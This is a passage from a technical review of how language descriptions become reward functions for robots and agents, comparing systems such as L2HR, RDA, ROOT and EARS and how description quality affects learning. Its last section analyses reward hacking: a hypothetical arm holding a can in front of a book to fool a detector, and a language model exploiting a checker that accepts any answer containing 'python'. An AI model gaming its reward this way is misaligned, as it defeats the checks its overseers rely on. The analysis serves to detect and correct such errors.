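Qian and colleagues kept a hand-written reward for completing the task and used the language model only for additional preferences. Their system, L2HR (Language to Hierarchical Rewards), writes two reward functions. The high-level function scores the choice of the next subtask, such as fetching food, given the previous subtask. The low-level function scores each movement given the current subtask.

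Suppose the rescue robot should finish delivering one type of supply before starting on the other. Delivering food and then a medical kit leaves the same supplies on the map as delivering a kit and then food, but the robot should fetch another kit in the first case and more food in the second. A reward that depends only on the map and the robot's next movement would be the same in both cases. Adding the last delivery to the state would also solve the problem, much as Harrison and Riedl added the agent's position in a story.

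Without access to the previous subtask, GPT-4o sometimes wrote code that looked sensible but did nothing. One function was meant to give the robot a bonus for choosing the right type of item, based on a comparison between its next item and a variable for the last delivery. GPT-4o had set that variable to −1, with a comment that its value would come from the context, but no other line changed it, so the robot could never earn the bonus.

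GPT-4o wrote 24 candidate rewards of each kind for three simulations. The table shows how many of the resulting policies followed every wish as well as possible, counting only policies that completed the task:

| Simulation and wishes | One reward, by GPT-4o | Two levels, by GPT-4o | Two levels, by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue: finish one type of supply first, avoid danger while delivering | 12.5% | 69.2% | 80% |
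| Apples and eggs: alternate them, avoid the stool when handling eggs | 0% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Salad: chop the ingredients in a set order | 10% | 92.9% | 100% |

Excluding failed policies makes the method look more reliable than it is. The percentages for the rescue task imply that only 13 of the 24 two-level candidates produced a policy that completed it.

In the salad task, a single reward written by experts also reached 100%, so two levels were not necessary. GPT-4o could rarely write that single reward because it had to work out from coordinates which ingredient the robot was chopping. With two levels, it could refer to a subtask called "chop onion". Translating a description into code is easier when the simulator already has names for the things people talk about.

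Qian and colleagues also recruited 40 people in the United States to judge the results and kept the answers of 30, 15 for the rescue task and 15 for the salad. Each person read the wishes, watched four or six videos without knowing which method had produced them, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot followed the wishes. The two-level policies averaged 4.76 for finishing one type of supply first, compared with 2.42 for the single-reward policies, and 4.47 for the chopping order, compared with 1.70. The two methods received similar ratings for avoiding danger, probably because the robot's state already shows whether it is carrying something.

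The researchers wrote the wishes, and the participants only rated videos. The researchers also excluded anyone who answered questions about the wishes incorrectly. This exclusion makes sense when testing whether a robot obeys a request, but it removes people who might have understood the words differently.

### RDA

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) presents RDA, which uses images of the trained agent to revise the reward. GPT-5 first divides the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward functions, each with terms for the subtasks. The system trains a policy with each function, then gives GPT-5 images from several attempts along with the reward values. GPT-5 scores every subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score. The system keeps the reward whose policy scored best, and GPT-5 revises it, sometimes also rewording a subtask.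 This continues for five rounds.

In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk to a box, place both hands behind it and push it smoothly to a target. An early policy leaned its body against the box instead. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact and changed the code so that the reward for moving the box depended on the lower of the two hands' contact scores. An earlier version had used the average. If one hand scores 0.8 and the other 0, the average of 0.4 still gives the robot some reward for moving the box, while the lower score gives it none.

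The hovering problem described at the beginning of this reference also occurred with RDA. A robot arm collected a high reward by holding a charger just in front of a socket, and never plugged it in. GPT-5's analysis showed that the reward hardly increased over the last stretch to the socket. The revised code added a term that rises steeply within the final centimetre, and RDA was the only method tested that solved this task.

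The researchers measured success with each benchmark's own rule. To measure alignment with the instruction, they had GPT-4.1 rate five videos per policy, four times each, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Measure | Hand-written reward | Eureka | RDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Success | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
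| 4 humanoid tasks | Alignment | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Success | 0.08 | Slightly above RDA | 0.42 |

On the humanoid tasks, Eureka succeeded slightly more often than RDA but followed the instruction less closely. For example, Eureka's robot threw the box to the target. RDA's robot was already getting the box to the target every time when its alignment was only 0.30, and later revisions raised its alignment to 0.68.

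The alignment measure probably favours RDA. RDA selects rewards using GPT-5's assessment of their results, and a related model from the same company then scores the videos. Eureka has no access to images when it revises a reward. No people rated the videos, so some of RDA's advantage could come from biases that the two models share. Still, images clearly affected the revisions. On the box and charger tasks, adding image analysis to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Dividing the task into subtasks then raised success to 1.0 but barely changed alignment.

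The tabletop instructions came from the benchmark, and Lee, Subramanian and colleagues wrote the humanoid ones. In both cases GPT-5 also received the code that defines success, so RDA, like Eureka, did not need to infer the goal from the instructions alone. RDA also had trouble when an early step competed with a later one. In a basketball task, for example, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it.

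### ROOT

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) studies requests about style, such as asking a four-legged robot to trot. The system keeps a tree of every attempt, including the reward code, the trained policy, what the videos showed and what the system concluded. If a revision makes the behaviour worse, the system can return to an earlier attempt and try something else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposes each revision, criticises the proposal and makes the final choice, while Gemini 3.1 Pro describes the videos.

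The researchers measured the result in three ways. Three other vision-language models rated posture and limb coordination from 1 to 5. A program computed a score from the simulator's data, based mostly on which feet touched the ground together. For three of the seven tasks, people also watched pairs of videos and chose the one that better matched the request.

The models gave ROOT the highest average rating, 4.14, compared with 3.56 for the best of five other systems. However, the ratings and the simulator scores sometimes disagreed badly. LAPP, in the table below, learns from a language model's preferences between attempts.

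| Request | System | Models' rating | Simulator score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Trot | Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| Trot | LAPP | 3.94 | 0% |
| Crawl sideways like a crab | ROOT | 4.44 | 47.7% |
| Crawl sideways like a crab | Text2Reward | 2.72 | 65.2% |
| Creep like a spider | ROOT | 3.89 | 35.5% |
| Creep like a spider | LAPP | 3.89 | 54.4% |

The trot score multiplies separate scores for staying upright, keeping the right speed, coordinating the feet and moving smoothly, so a robot that fails at any one gets close to zero. Even so, a rating of 4.61 for a policy that scored 9.8% suggests the models missed something important.

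People preferred ROOT to the other systems in 51% to 63% of comparisons, excluding ties. They favoured it for the crab and spider movements even though some other systems had higher simulator scores, so those scores may leave out part of what people look for. But the preference was modest, and the comparisons pooled all the other systems, including some whose policies scored below 2% in the simulator.

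Removing the record of past attempts lowered the average simulator score on three tasks from 51.2% to 10.7%. Removing the video descriptions as well lowered it to 1.9%. Each score comes from testing one selected policy three times, not from repeating the whole search, so luck may account for some of the difference. The researchers also ran a trotting policy on a real robot without further training, and the robot kept the correct diagonal rhythm.

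The requests were more technical than most people's would be. The full request for a trot specified which legs should move together, and a language model then expanded it with relevant measurements and likely failures. For trotting and pacing, the prompt also required five standard reward terms, including one for the timing of the robot's footsteps. Those experiments therefore give little evidence of what ROOT could do if a person only said "trot".

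### Marking criteria written by experts

Written descriptions can also provide rewards for training language models themselves. If a program can check an answer, as with some mathematics and code, the result can be the reward. Programs can't check medical advice this way, so in 2025 and 2026 developers also used marking criteria written by experts. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might award 5 points for telling the person to call an ambulance and 3 for asking when the pain began, and deduct 4 for suggesting a dose without asking about allergies. Another language model marks each answer against these criteria. An answer that recommends an ambulance but also suggests a dose without asking about allergies would earn 5 − 4 = 1. The expert describes what good work contains rather than how they would do it, and supplies the numbers, which GPT-4o had to make up for the stool. The marking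 model still has to interpret vague criteria, and the list can omit things the expert takes for granted.

### Reward code compared with learned detectors

A general-purpose language model can write reward code for a new task straight away, without examples that pair behaviour with descriptions. LOReL, by contrast, started with 3,000 recordings that crowd workers had described, and Robometer learned from more than a million. People can also read the code. Someone who thinks 1.5 is too close to the stool can change the number, but an equivalent change to a neural network is much harder to make.

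The main limitation is that the code can use only quantities the simulator already provides. Someone has to build a simulator that contains the stool and tracks its position. In the box task, the instruction specified firm contact, but the simulator's code listed hand positions and no measure of touch, so GPT-5 used closeness instead. Under GPT-5's first formula, a hand 5 centimetres from the back of the box could earn up to 61% of the contact score without touching it.

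If all training takes place in simulation, a real robot doesn't need to measure these quantities to calculate rewards, but its policy still needs its own inputs to act. When Xie, Zhao and colleagues moved their policies to a real arm, they used a depth camera and an image model to estimate where the objects were. A learned detector can evaluate camera images directly, so it is better suited to training outside a simulator. The two approaches can also be combined, as in RM-VLM, where a vision-language model checks whether the conditions in a written reward machine hold.

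Revising the code after training can correct a bad assumption only if a person or a model detects the result. RDA and ROOT rely on vision-language models for this, and Memmel and colleagues found that such models tend to score a robot as if it had followed its instructions. A model might detect a robot throwing a box, but it cannot determine how close to the stool this particular person will let the robot go.

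A narrated demonstration could supply some of the missing numbers. If a teacher says "I'm keeping the egg away from the stool" and never comes within 80 centimetres of the stool, the recording is better evidence for the distance than a language model's guess. L2HR, RDA and ROOT don't use demonstrations to write the reward, although Qian and colleagues used some to help train the policies for the salad task. ELEMENTAL, a 2025 system that Sadikoglu and colleagues describe, comes closer to learning from narrated demonstrations because it combines features proposed by a model with inverse reinforcement learning from visual demonstrations.

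## How the quality of a description changes the learned policy

Two teachers can describe the same task differently, and an agent may learn different behaviour from each description. The cleanest test of this would give one learning system several descriptions of the same task and change nothing else, but only a few studies come close to that.

Most of the evidence concerns four aspects of quality. Suppose a teacher carries a mug past a laptop and talks about it:

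- Completeness is whether the description covers everything that matters. "I am carrying the mug to the sink" leaves out the laptop.
- Terms the agent can ground are words it can link to something it detects. "I am keeping it away from that thing" refers to the laptop, but a system that receives only the words can't tell.
- A stated purpose explains the action, as in "so that I don't spill coffee on the keyboard".
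- The amount of detail is how precise the description is. "At least 30 centimetres away" is more detailed than "away".

### Leaving out part of the task

The LEARN experiments came close to isolating the effect of the description. Goyal and colleagues trained separate agents with three workers' descriptions of the same route, with the same starting point, goal and scoring network.

In one task, the character had to go left, pass under some skulls and climb down a ladder. Two workers mentioned going down in their descriptions, and one didn't. The table shows how the network's score (its estimate of how well the behaviour matched the description) correlated with the share of time the agent spent on three of the actions.

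| Description | Left | Down | Up | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "go to the left and go under skulls and then down the ladder" | 0.33 | 0.16 | −0.49 | Significantly faster |
| "go to the left and then go down the ladder" | 0.28 | 0.36 | −0.35 | Significantly faster |
| "move to the left and go under the skulls" | 0.27 | −0.63 | −0.60 | No significant difference |

All three sentences encouraged the agent to go left. But with the sentence that left out the ladder, the score tended to fall as the agent went down more, about as strongly as when it went up more. The worker never told the agent to stay off the ladder, but the network had presumably learned from its training clips that players rarely do things their description leaves out, so it treated the omission as evidence against going down. Sumers and colleagues deliberately built a similar inference into their pragmatic learner.

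Leaving a detail out of a description matters when the system could have used that detail. "Go to the left and then go down the ladder" doesn't mention the skulls, but this did no harm because LEARN receives no picture of the game and couldn't have used the word.

A missing step can probably do more harm than the experiment shows. The agents earned a separate reward for reaching the goal, so they could still discover the ladder. In a system such as LOReL, where the sentence defines the goal, the agent would have no reason to go down.

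Random errors seem to matter less than missing steps. On another task, Goyal and colleagues added random noise to the network's score, and even with large noise the agents learned faster than agents without language. Random errors push the agent in different directions and tend to cancel out, whereas a missing step pushes it the same way throughout training.

The comparison covers one task and three sentences, which differ in wording as well as completeness. Still, the reversed correlation for going down is hard to explain any other way.

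### Words the agent cannot ground

LEARN significantly slowed learning in one of its 15 tasks because of the vocabulary in the descriptions. Two of the three descriptions were "Jump once then down" and "jump once and climb down the stick". A person would understand both, but the network's score barely correlated with jumping (0.07 and 0.11). For "Jump once then down", the score correlated about as strongly with going left (0.51) as with going down (0.50), although the description doesn't mention going left.

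Goyal and colleagues suggest that "jump" was hard to learn because the game has separate actions for jumping on the spot, jumping left and jumping right, and people use the same word for all three. Poor spelling caused much less trouble. For a different task, one worker's description, "move on spider and down on the lader", produced nearly the same correlations as "climb down the ladder".

*From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) tested whether brief advice could help people choose words that a learning system can use. The 26 participants commented on an agent's attempts, so they were reacting to mistakes rather than describing a task they performed themselves.

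The agent took ten steps across a grid that contained landmarks such as a clock and a couch. Participants could see a grey path that the agent was supposed to follow, but the agent couldn't. After each attempt, the participant typed a comment and the system processed it as follows:

1. GPT-4o received the comment, the squares the agent had visited and the positions of the landmarks.
2. It decided whether the comment judged the attempt or suggested something new. "To the left of the lamp is good" could do either.
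3. It listed the squares that the comment referred to, and labelled each one 1 if it seemed to be on the path and 0 if it didn't.
4. The agent updated its estimate of the reward for each labelled square.
5. The agent planned the ten-step route with the highest total estimated reward, and tried it.

The estimate for a square is the mean of a beta distribution, a standard way of representing uncertainty about a probability:

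estimate = (0.5 + number of positive labels) / (1 + number of labels).

The estimate for every square starts at 0.5. One positive label raises it to 1.5/2 = 0.75, and one negative label lowers it to 0.25. If GPT-4o correctly labels a square positive from one comment but wrongly labels it negative from the next, the estimate returns to 0.5, which cancels the effect of the first comment.

Without advice, participants often wrote things that the system couldn't use. One told the agent to follow the grey path to the star. This would be clear to anyone looking at the screen, but the agent couldn't see the path or the star, and finding them was the whole task. Another told it to return to its first attempt, but GPT-4o received only the latest one.

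The researchers then gave participants two short paragraphs of guidance. In substance, it made five points:

- Judge each attempt separately, without comparing it to earlier ones.
- Don't mention the grey path, the starting circle or the star, because the agent doesn't know where they are.
- Avoid directions of movement, such as "go up" or "turn right later".
- Identify places by when the agent reached them ("step number 6") or by the furniture ("to the left of the couch").
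- Make clear which of those places are good and which are bad.

With this guidance, one participant approved the first two steps, then told the agent to pass above the clock and through the toilet. GPT-4o could turn each part of that feedback into a label.

The researchers compared guided and unguided comments with four other kinds of feedback. The table shows how often the agent followed the target path exactly after four rounds:

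| Feedback after each attempt | Exact success |
|---|---|
| Correct total reward for the whole attempt | 0% |
| Correct reward for each square visited | 25.0% |
| A person's choice between two attempts | 0% |
| A comment, reduced to how positive it was overall | 0% |
| A comment, labelled by GPT-4o, without guidance | 0% |
| A comment, labelled by GPT-4o, with guidance | 25.5% |

The last figure corresponds to 13 of 51 runs. Guidance also raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's labels by 19.1%, to 70.6%. If that increase is in percentage points, like another accuracy difference in the paper, the labels were right only about half the time without guidance, which is no better than chance.

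A single guided comment reduced the agent's average error by 42%, more than a round of perfectly correct rewards did. Correct rewards cover only the squares the agent has already visited, while a comment such as "go above the clock" can send it somewhere new. After four rounds, average error was lower with correct rewards than with guided comments, though the comments had still cut it to about a third of its starting value.

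The guidance seems to have made the comments clearer to people as well as to GPT-4o. People interpreting the comments agreed with one another twice as much when the writer had received guidance. The guided group was also the only one whose comments produced more positive labels than negative ones, by 1.25 to 1. A positive label is usually more useful here, because knowing that one square is wrong still leaves many possible routes.

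These results don't show that the same advice would work elsewhere, because the researchers wrote it after seeing which comments failed in this game. Even with guidance, almost 30% of the labels were wrong and three quarters of the runs failed to reproduce the path. The language model was also part of the problem, since replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 reduced the error by another 23%. A current model might need less careful phrasing.

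The guidance also conflicts with what would work for LEARN. Participants had to avoid "go up" because the grid agent's reward depended on squares, not movements. LEARN scores movements, so it could use "go left" but not "above the clock". Tung and colleagues' detector needs two objects and the relationship between them. Teachers therefore need to know what their system can detect, because a sentence that is well phrased for one system can be useless to another.

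Researchers can also change the scene instead of the teacher's vocabulary. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues added coloured circles and a frame counter to the video of a simulated robot arm, so people could write "go to the left of the blue circle" or criticise the movement "from frame 4 to 8" without knowing about joint angles. Ten comments raised the arm's reward by 40%.

In a third test, the agent had to turn a Rubik's cube until the front showed an orange X. An agent trained with a correct hand-written reward got stuck with three of the five squares in place, but the language-trained agent completed the pattern after ten comments. A comment can name the one square that is still wrong, such as the top right corner.

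### Letting the robot ask what a word refers to

Even a word the robot recognizes can refer to several objects. For example, "Place the cup on the tray" is ambiguous when there are two cups. In *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction*, Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to detect ambiguous goal statements and ask the user which object they meant.

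In 20 trials of each condition, a real robot arm using this model succeeded 97.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the best version without it. Most of the difference came from trials in which the user wanted a different object from the one in the demonstrations, such as a yellow cup instead of a blue one. The success rates in those trials were 97% with the model and 10% without it, compared with 97% and 89% in the other trials. The version without the model could not learn that the user wanted a different object, so this comparison reflects the value of identifying the object more than the quality of the question.

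The model was also poor at deciding when to ask. On photographs of real rooms, only 48% of the requests it flagged were ambiguous, compared with about half of all requests, so flagging at random would have worked about as well. It flagged roughly four in five requests, which caught most ambiguities but would soon annoy a user.

The robot learned by imitating five demonstrations, not from a reward, so the results apply only indirectly to reward learning. But a reward function that refers to the wrong cup would cause the same failure. Masked IRL uses the demonstrated path to work out what a vague sentence means, which works only if the path distinguishes between the possible meanings.

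### Explaining the purpose of an action

The best evidence about stated purpose comes from narrated demonstrations. For *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, Kim, He and colleagues (2025) asked 20 experienced football players to teach tactics to a computer. Each player wore a mixed-reality headset, acted out a tactic among virtual players, and explained it aloud. The headset recorded the spots they marked with a controller, so "move around here" referred to a definite place.

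A vision-language model turned two of these demonstrations into a program rather than a reward function. To measure correctness, participants watched the program play and scored it against a list of requirements, such as passing to a teammate. To measure completeness, they drew their own flow chart of the tactic, and the researchers calculated how much of it appeared in the program's flow chart. Correctness averaged 70% and completeness 77%, with wide variation between participants.

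Ten participants produced a program that scored above 80% on at least one measure. Nine of them had explained why they acted as they did. One, for example, said they passed so that a teammate running forward could score. Seven had covered more than one possible outcome, for instance by saying to shoot if the way was clear and pass if it wasn't.

Among the ten lower-scoring participants, three gave no reasons and four didn't consider alternatives. Kim and colleagues present this as the opposite pattern to the higher-scoring group's, but the contrast may be small. As many as seven of the lower-scoring participants may have given reasons, compared with nine in the higher-scoring group, and as many as six may have considered alternatives, compared with seven. Differences of that size could easily be chance.

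Even a clear difference would only be a correlation. Participants chose how to narrate, and someone who coaches well may both explain more and demonstrate more clearly. They taught three different tactics, which may not have been equally easy, and they scored their own programs. A better test would pair the same recording with two narrations, one with reasons and one without.

One failure shows why stating a purpose might help but isn't always enough. A player moved to the side of the pitch to draw a defender away while staying close enough to a teammate to receive the ball, but explained only the first aim. The resulting program allowed any position on that side, including places near the goal and far from the teammate. The video showed the player staying close, but the model relied mostly on the words.

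The model also sometimes acted on irrelevant remarks. One participant finished a set of corrections with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model cut the program short. By then it no longer had the original demonstration, which would have made the meaning clearer. Long narrations will contain many remarks like this.

Stating the purpose of a task may matter more when the description is used to learn a reward than when it is used to learn a program. If the agent is rewarded when the team scores, it can work out what to do when a defender blocks the shot, whereas a program needs a separate instruction for that case. Listing alternatives may therefore matter less for rewards. But the stated purpose has to be the real one, and people sometimes misreport why they acted.

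### Measuring the effect of more detail

A more detailed description should leave the learner with less to guess. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in simulators of pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two different true rewards for each. They asked Gemini 3 to write a reward function from one of three prompts:

- In the version without a description, Gemini 3 received only the task and the simulator's variables.
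- The realistic description listed goals, outcomes to avoid and rough priorities, as a careful official or doctor might. In the pandemic task, one priority was to avoid tightening the rules when infections were low.
- The very detailed description also gave exchange rates. In the pandemic task, an extra 1% of the population in a critical condition was as bad as the strictest lockdown.

Language models wrote both kinds of description, using the true reward. For the detailed version, the model described the reward's code in words. A real official would not have this code, so the detailed version represents more precise knowledge than most teachers have.

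The researchers measured alignment by checking whether the learned reward ranked 500 simulated outcomes in the same order as the true one. For every pair of outcomes, the two rewards either agree or disagree about which is better. The score is

alignment = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / total pairs.

Suppose the true reward ranks three pandemics A, B, C from best to worst, and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. Both rank A above B and A above C, but they order B and C differently, so the score is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. If there are no ties, a score of 0.68 means that the two rewards order 84% of pairs the same way.

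Descriptions made a large difference for two of the six rewards. The first rewarded only average traffic speed, and alignment rose from 0.67 without a description to 0.94 with the realistic one and 1.00 with the detailed one. The second was based on the financial cost of diabetes treatment, and alignment rose from at most 0.2 without a description to 0.79 with the realistic one and 0.84 with the detailed one. Most people would expect an insulin system to aim for healthy blood sugar, so a model is unlikely to guess that its user cares more about cost.

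For an insulin reward that did focus on health, descriptions barely helped. Alignment was 0.16 without a description, 0.27 with the realistic one and 0.21 with the detailed one. The true reward used a curve on which the ideal blood sugar is about 139 milligrams per decilitre. The detailed description mentioned a "non-linear transformation" and a "target range" but gave neither the curve nor the range, both of which Gemini 3 needed.

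The two pandemic rewards differed in only one condition, but it made a large difference to alignment. One reward added a political penalty for tightening the rules when few people were infected. Without the penalty, alignment was 0.68 with the realistic description and 0.58 with the detailed one. With it, none of the three prompts led to a score above 0.4. The penalty applied only when less than 0.5% of the population was infected, critically ill or dead. The detailed description replaced that threshold with "negligible or very low", though it did give the size of the penalty. Tightening the rules by one level when nobody was infected lowered the reward as much as 100 time steps of the strictest lockdown.

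### Asking questions about a description

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also developed EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), in which a language model uses the description to choose between imagined outcomes instead of turning the description directly into a formula.

In the first stage, two copies of a language model discuss the task, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They agree on a small set of features (such as the number of critically ill people and the strictness of the lockdown), write code to measure them, and estimate a plausible range for each.

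In the second stage, EARS invents pairs of outcomes by choosing values within those ranges, and finds weights that agree with the answers. Suppose the reward subtracts a points for each unit of critical illness and b points for each unit of lockdown. The model has to choose between an outcome with 2 units of illness and 100 of lockdown, and one with 5 units of illness and 40 of lockdown. If it prefers less illness, then

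2a + 100b < 5a + 40b, so a > 20b.

The answer shows that a unit of illness matters more than 20 times as much as a unit of lockdown. EARS then looks for a pair on which the remaining candidate weights conflict most, and asks again. To make the choice easier, the options in each pair differ in at most two features. EARS does not need to run the simulator to learn the reward.

The table compares both ways of using the descriptions for five of the six rewards:

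| True reward | Direct, realistic | Direct, detailed | EARS, realistic | EARS, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, without the political penalty | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, health | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, cost | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed and safe distances | 0.27 | 0.17 | About 0 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, speed only | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

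For the insulin reward based on health, EARS scored about 0.85 with the same descriptions that had led to poor formulas. The descriptions therefore contained enough information to rank most outcomes correctly, even without the exact curve. Gemini 3 seems to have been much better at judging which of two patients was doing better than at writing a reward formula.

EARS could not fully make up for what a description left out. On the pandemic reward with the political penalty, it scored 0.32 with the detailed description. When the answers to the questions came from the true reward instead of a model's interpretation of the description, it scored 0.73. The features could express most of what mattered, so much of the loss must have come from the description or the model's interpretation of it.

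Extra detail made little difference to EARS in most rows. This is encouraging for ordinary teachers, because the realistic descriptions contained no exchange rates. However, each figure averages only three runs, and some results varied so much that a difference of 0.1 means little. The researchers also did not train agents with these rewards. A reward can rank most outcomes correctly and still give its highest score to a bad one, which an agent trained on that reward might find.

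### When a shorter description works better

More detail can make the result worse. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave five systems a detailed description of a walking task for a simulated humanoid, and later a vaguer one without explicit guidance on how to set up the problem. Each system had to define the whole learning problem, including the robot's inputs and actions, the reward, and when an attempt should end.

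Their own system, ARPG, makes these choices in a fixed order and checks them as it goes. The researchers compared it with two general-purpose coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, and with two language models that wrote everything in one go. The table shows how many of ten attempts produced a sound definition of the problem:

| System | Detailed description | Vague description |
|---|---|---|
| ARPG | 9 | 8 |
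| Codex | 1 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 0 |

Codex did much better with less information. Je-Gal and colleagues suggest that it could then rely on general knowledge about walking robots, whereas the long description gave it more constraints to reconcile. In one faulty definition, Codex ended the attempt if the robot's body dropped below 0.85 metres, although the task's limit was 0.6 metres, or if anything except the feet touched the ground firmly. The robot would therefore have had little chance to learn how to recover from a stumble.

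With only ten attempts per system, most of the differences could be noise, but a change from one success to seven would rarely happen by chance. ARPG's small drop is harder to interpret because ARPG used an older language model in the vague condition.

In a record of ARPG's corrections, most of those made with the vague description concerned the objective and the quantities needed to measure progress towards it. Fewer concerned the robot's physical limits, probably because ARPG could read these from the robot's design file. A teacher with little time should therefore describe what counts as success before describing the equipment.

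A correct problem definition doesn't guarantee a good policy. With the detailed description, ARPG defined the walking problem correctly in nine of ten attempts, but only four led to a robot that walked well enough to pass. Je-Gal and colleagues attribute some of the failures in their experiments to badly balanced reward weights. Ordinary descriptions rarely specify these weights.

### The evidence for each aspect

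Only the experiments on completeness and phrasing trained agents with rewards derived from the descriptions and compared how well the agents learned. The other experiments evaluated imitation, a program, the ranking of outcomes or the definition of a learning problem.

| Aspect | Study | Kind of language | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Goyal and colleagues | Crowd workers' descriptions of a recorded route | Two sentences that mentioned going down sped up learning. One that left it out discouraged going down and gave no significant benefit. |
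| Terms the agent can ground | Martín-Urcelay and colleagues | Comments on the agent's attempts | Guidance on phrasing raised label accuracy by 19.1% and exact success from 0% to 25.5%. |
| Terms the agent can ground | Chisari and colleagues | Goal statements and answers to the robot's questions | Success was 97.1% with clarification and 69.6% without, mostly because the robot could identify a new object. |
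| Stated purpose | Kim and colleagues | Narrated demonstrations | Nine of the ten higher-scoring participants gave reasons. This is a correlation, and the difference from the other ten may be small. |
| Amount of detail | Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Goal statements written by language models | Descriptions greatly improved alignment for some rewards. Adding more detail to a realistic description had mixed effects. |
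| Amount of detail | Je-Gal and colleagues | Goal statements | With a vaguer description, Codex rose from one success in ten to seven, while the other systems changed little. |

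## Errors in the learned reward and how they are found and corrected

Even a reward learned from a good description will contain some mistakes, and training can turn a rare mistake into the agent's normal behaviour. The agent tries many actions and repeats those that earn the most reward, so if the reward model scores an easily reached failure as a success, the agent will probably find that failure and repeat it every time.

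### A can held in front of the book

Suppose a robot arm has to put a can on a book, and a detector checks the result in a flat image from one camera. The detector accepts the image if the bottom edge of the can's box meets the top edge of the book's box. A can standing on the book passes this test, but so does a can that the gripper holds in mid-air between the camera and the book, provided the two edges line up in the image. The nearer can looks slightly larger, but the detector can't reject it for that reason because it has to allow for cans of different sizes.

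Suppose also that an attempt ends when the detector accepts it, and that random movements lead to these results:

| End of the attempt | Share of random attempts | Steps needed | Detector's reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can on the book | 1% | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Can held in front of the book | 4% | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Anything else | 95% | – | 0 | 0 |

The detector classifies 96% of these attempts correctly, but four out of five rewards go to the wrong behaviour, so the agent will probably discover that behaviour first. The wrong behaviour also earns a larger discounted reward, because it is rewarded at the fourth step instead of the eighth. With γ = 0.99, the two rewards are worth 0.99³ = 0.97 and 0.99⁷ = 0.93. The best policy under this reward therefore holds the can in front of the book every time, and the detector then misclassifies every attempt.

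The arm in Tung and colleagues' experiments couldn't have done this, because it always dropped the object after five moves, but an arm that controls when it lets go could.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) observed a similar failure when they trained a simulated arm to assemble a nut using only yes-or-no rewards from a vision-language model. The model often labeled the task a success before it was complete. The arm's total reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task.

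Errors in the learned reward may not be visible at first. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high learned reward usually accompanies good behaviour early in training. Later, training takes the agent into situations unlike those the reward model learned from, and a high reward no longer reliably indicates good behaviour.

### Accepting failures and missing successes

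A reward model can accept a failure (a false positive) or reject a success (a false negative). Suppose a reward model for placing a can on a book recognises only 70% of successes but never accepts a failure. A policy that always succeeds earns an average of 0.7 per attempt, and one that always fails earns nothing. The agent has fewer rewards to learn from, but the policy that always succeeds still earns the most.

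If the same detector also accepts 90% of cans held in front of the book, holding the can there earns an average reward of 0.9, which is more than success earns. If it accepted only 50%, success would still earn more. A false positive is therefore most dangerous when it is more reliable, or easier to obtain, than the reward for a real success.

The same thing happens when language models are trained, where a program or another model often checks the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in such checkers. In one controlled experiment on arithmetic, researchers made the checker accept any answer that contained the word "python". The trained model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. A false positive that occurred only half the time did not cause such a drop, because the model could get more reward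 by answering correctly. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trick earned and how often the model used it before training.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, compared the two kinds of error in agents that follow instructions. They started with a perfect reward for reaching each subgoal, then either removed some of these rewards or added one-off rewards of 0.1 at locations unrelated to the task. The added rewards, or false positives, did more harm. The comparison is not quite even, because they removed rewards from a percentage of the subgoals but added them to the same percentage of the whole map, which contains many more locations. They also acknowledge that their long, difficult tasks may exaggerate the effect of false positives.

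A survey result from code generation gives a better-matched comparison, because the checker was equally informative overall in both cases. A model trained with mostly false negatives scored 16.0, and one trained with mostly false positives scored 14.6, compared with 20.8 for training without errors. The difference between the two error types is fairly small, but the errors were random, so there was no consistent flaw for the model to learn to exploit.

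Failing to detect successes can still be a serious problem. If the detector rejects every success an untrained arm is likely to reach, such as a can placed crookedly near the edge of the book, the arm has nothing to learn from.

### Why random errors do less harm than consistent ones

If errors depend only on whether an attempt succeeded, a policy with success rate p earns, on average,

a + (1 − a − b)p,

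where a is the share of failures accepted and b is the share of successes rejected. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a policy that succeeds half the time earns 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.45, and one that succeeds 80% of the time earns 0.66. The gap between them has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.21, so learning will be slower, but the better policy still earns more. That holds as long as a and b add up to less than 1. At exactly 1, the reward contains no information, and above 1 it favours failure.

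*On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that, for a standard learning method, adding independent noise that averages to zero to the reward does not change the average direction of learning. The noise makes each update less reliable, so the agent needs more attempts.

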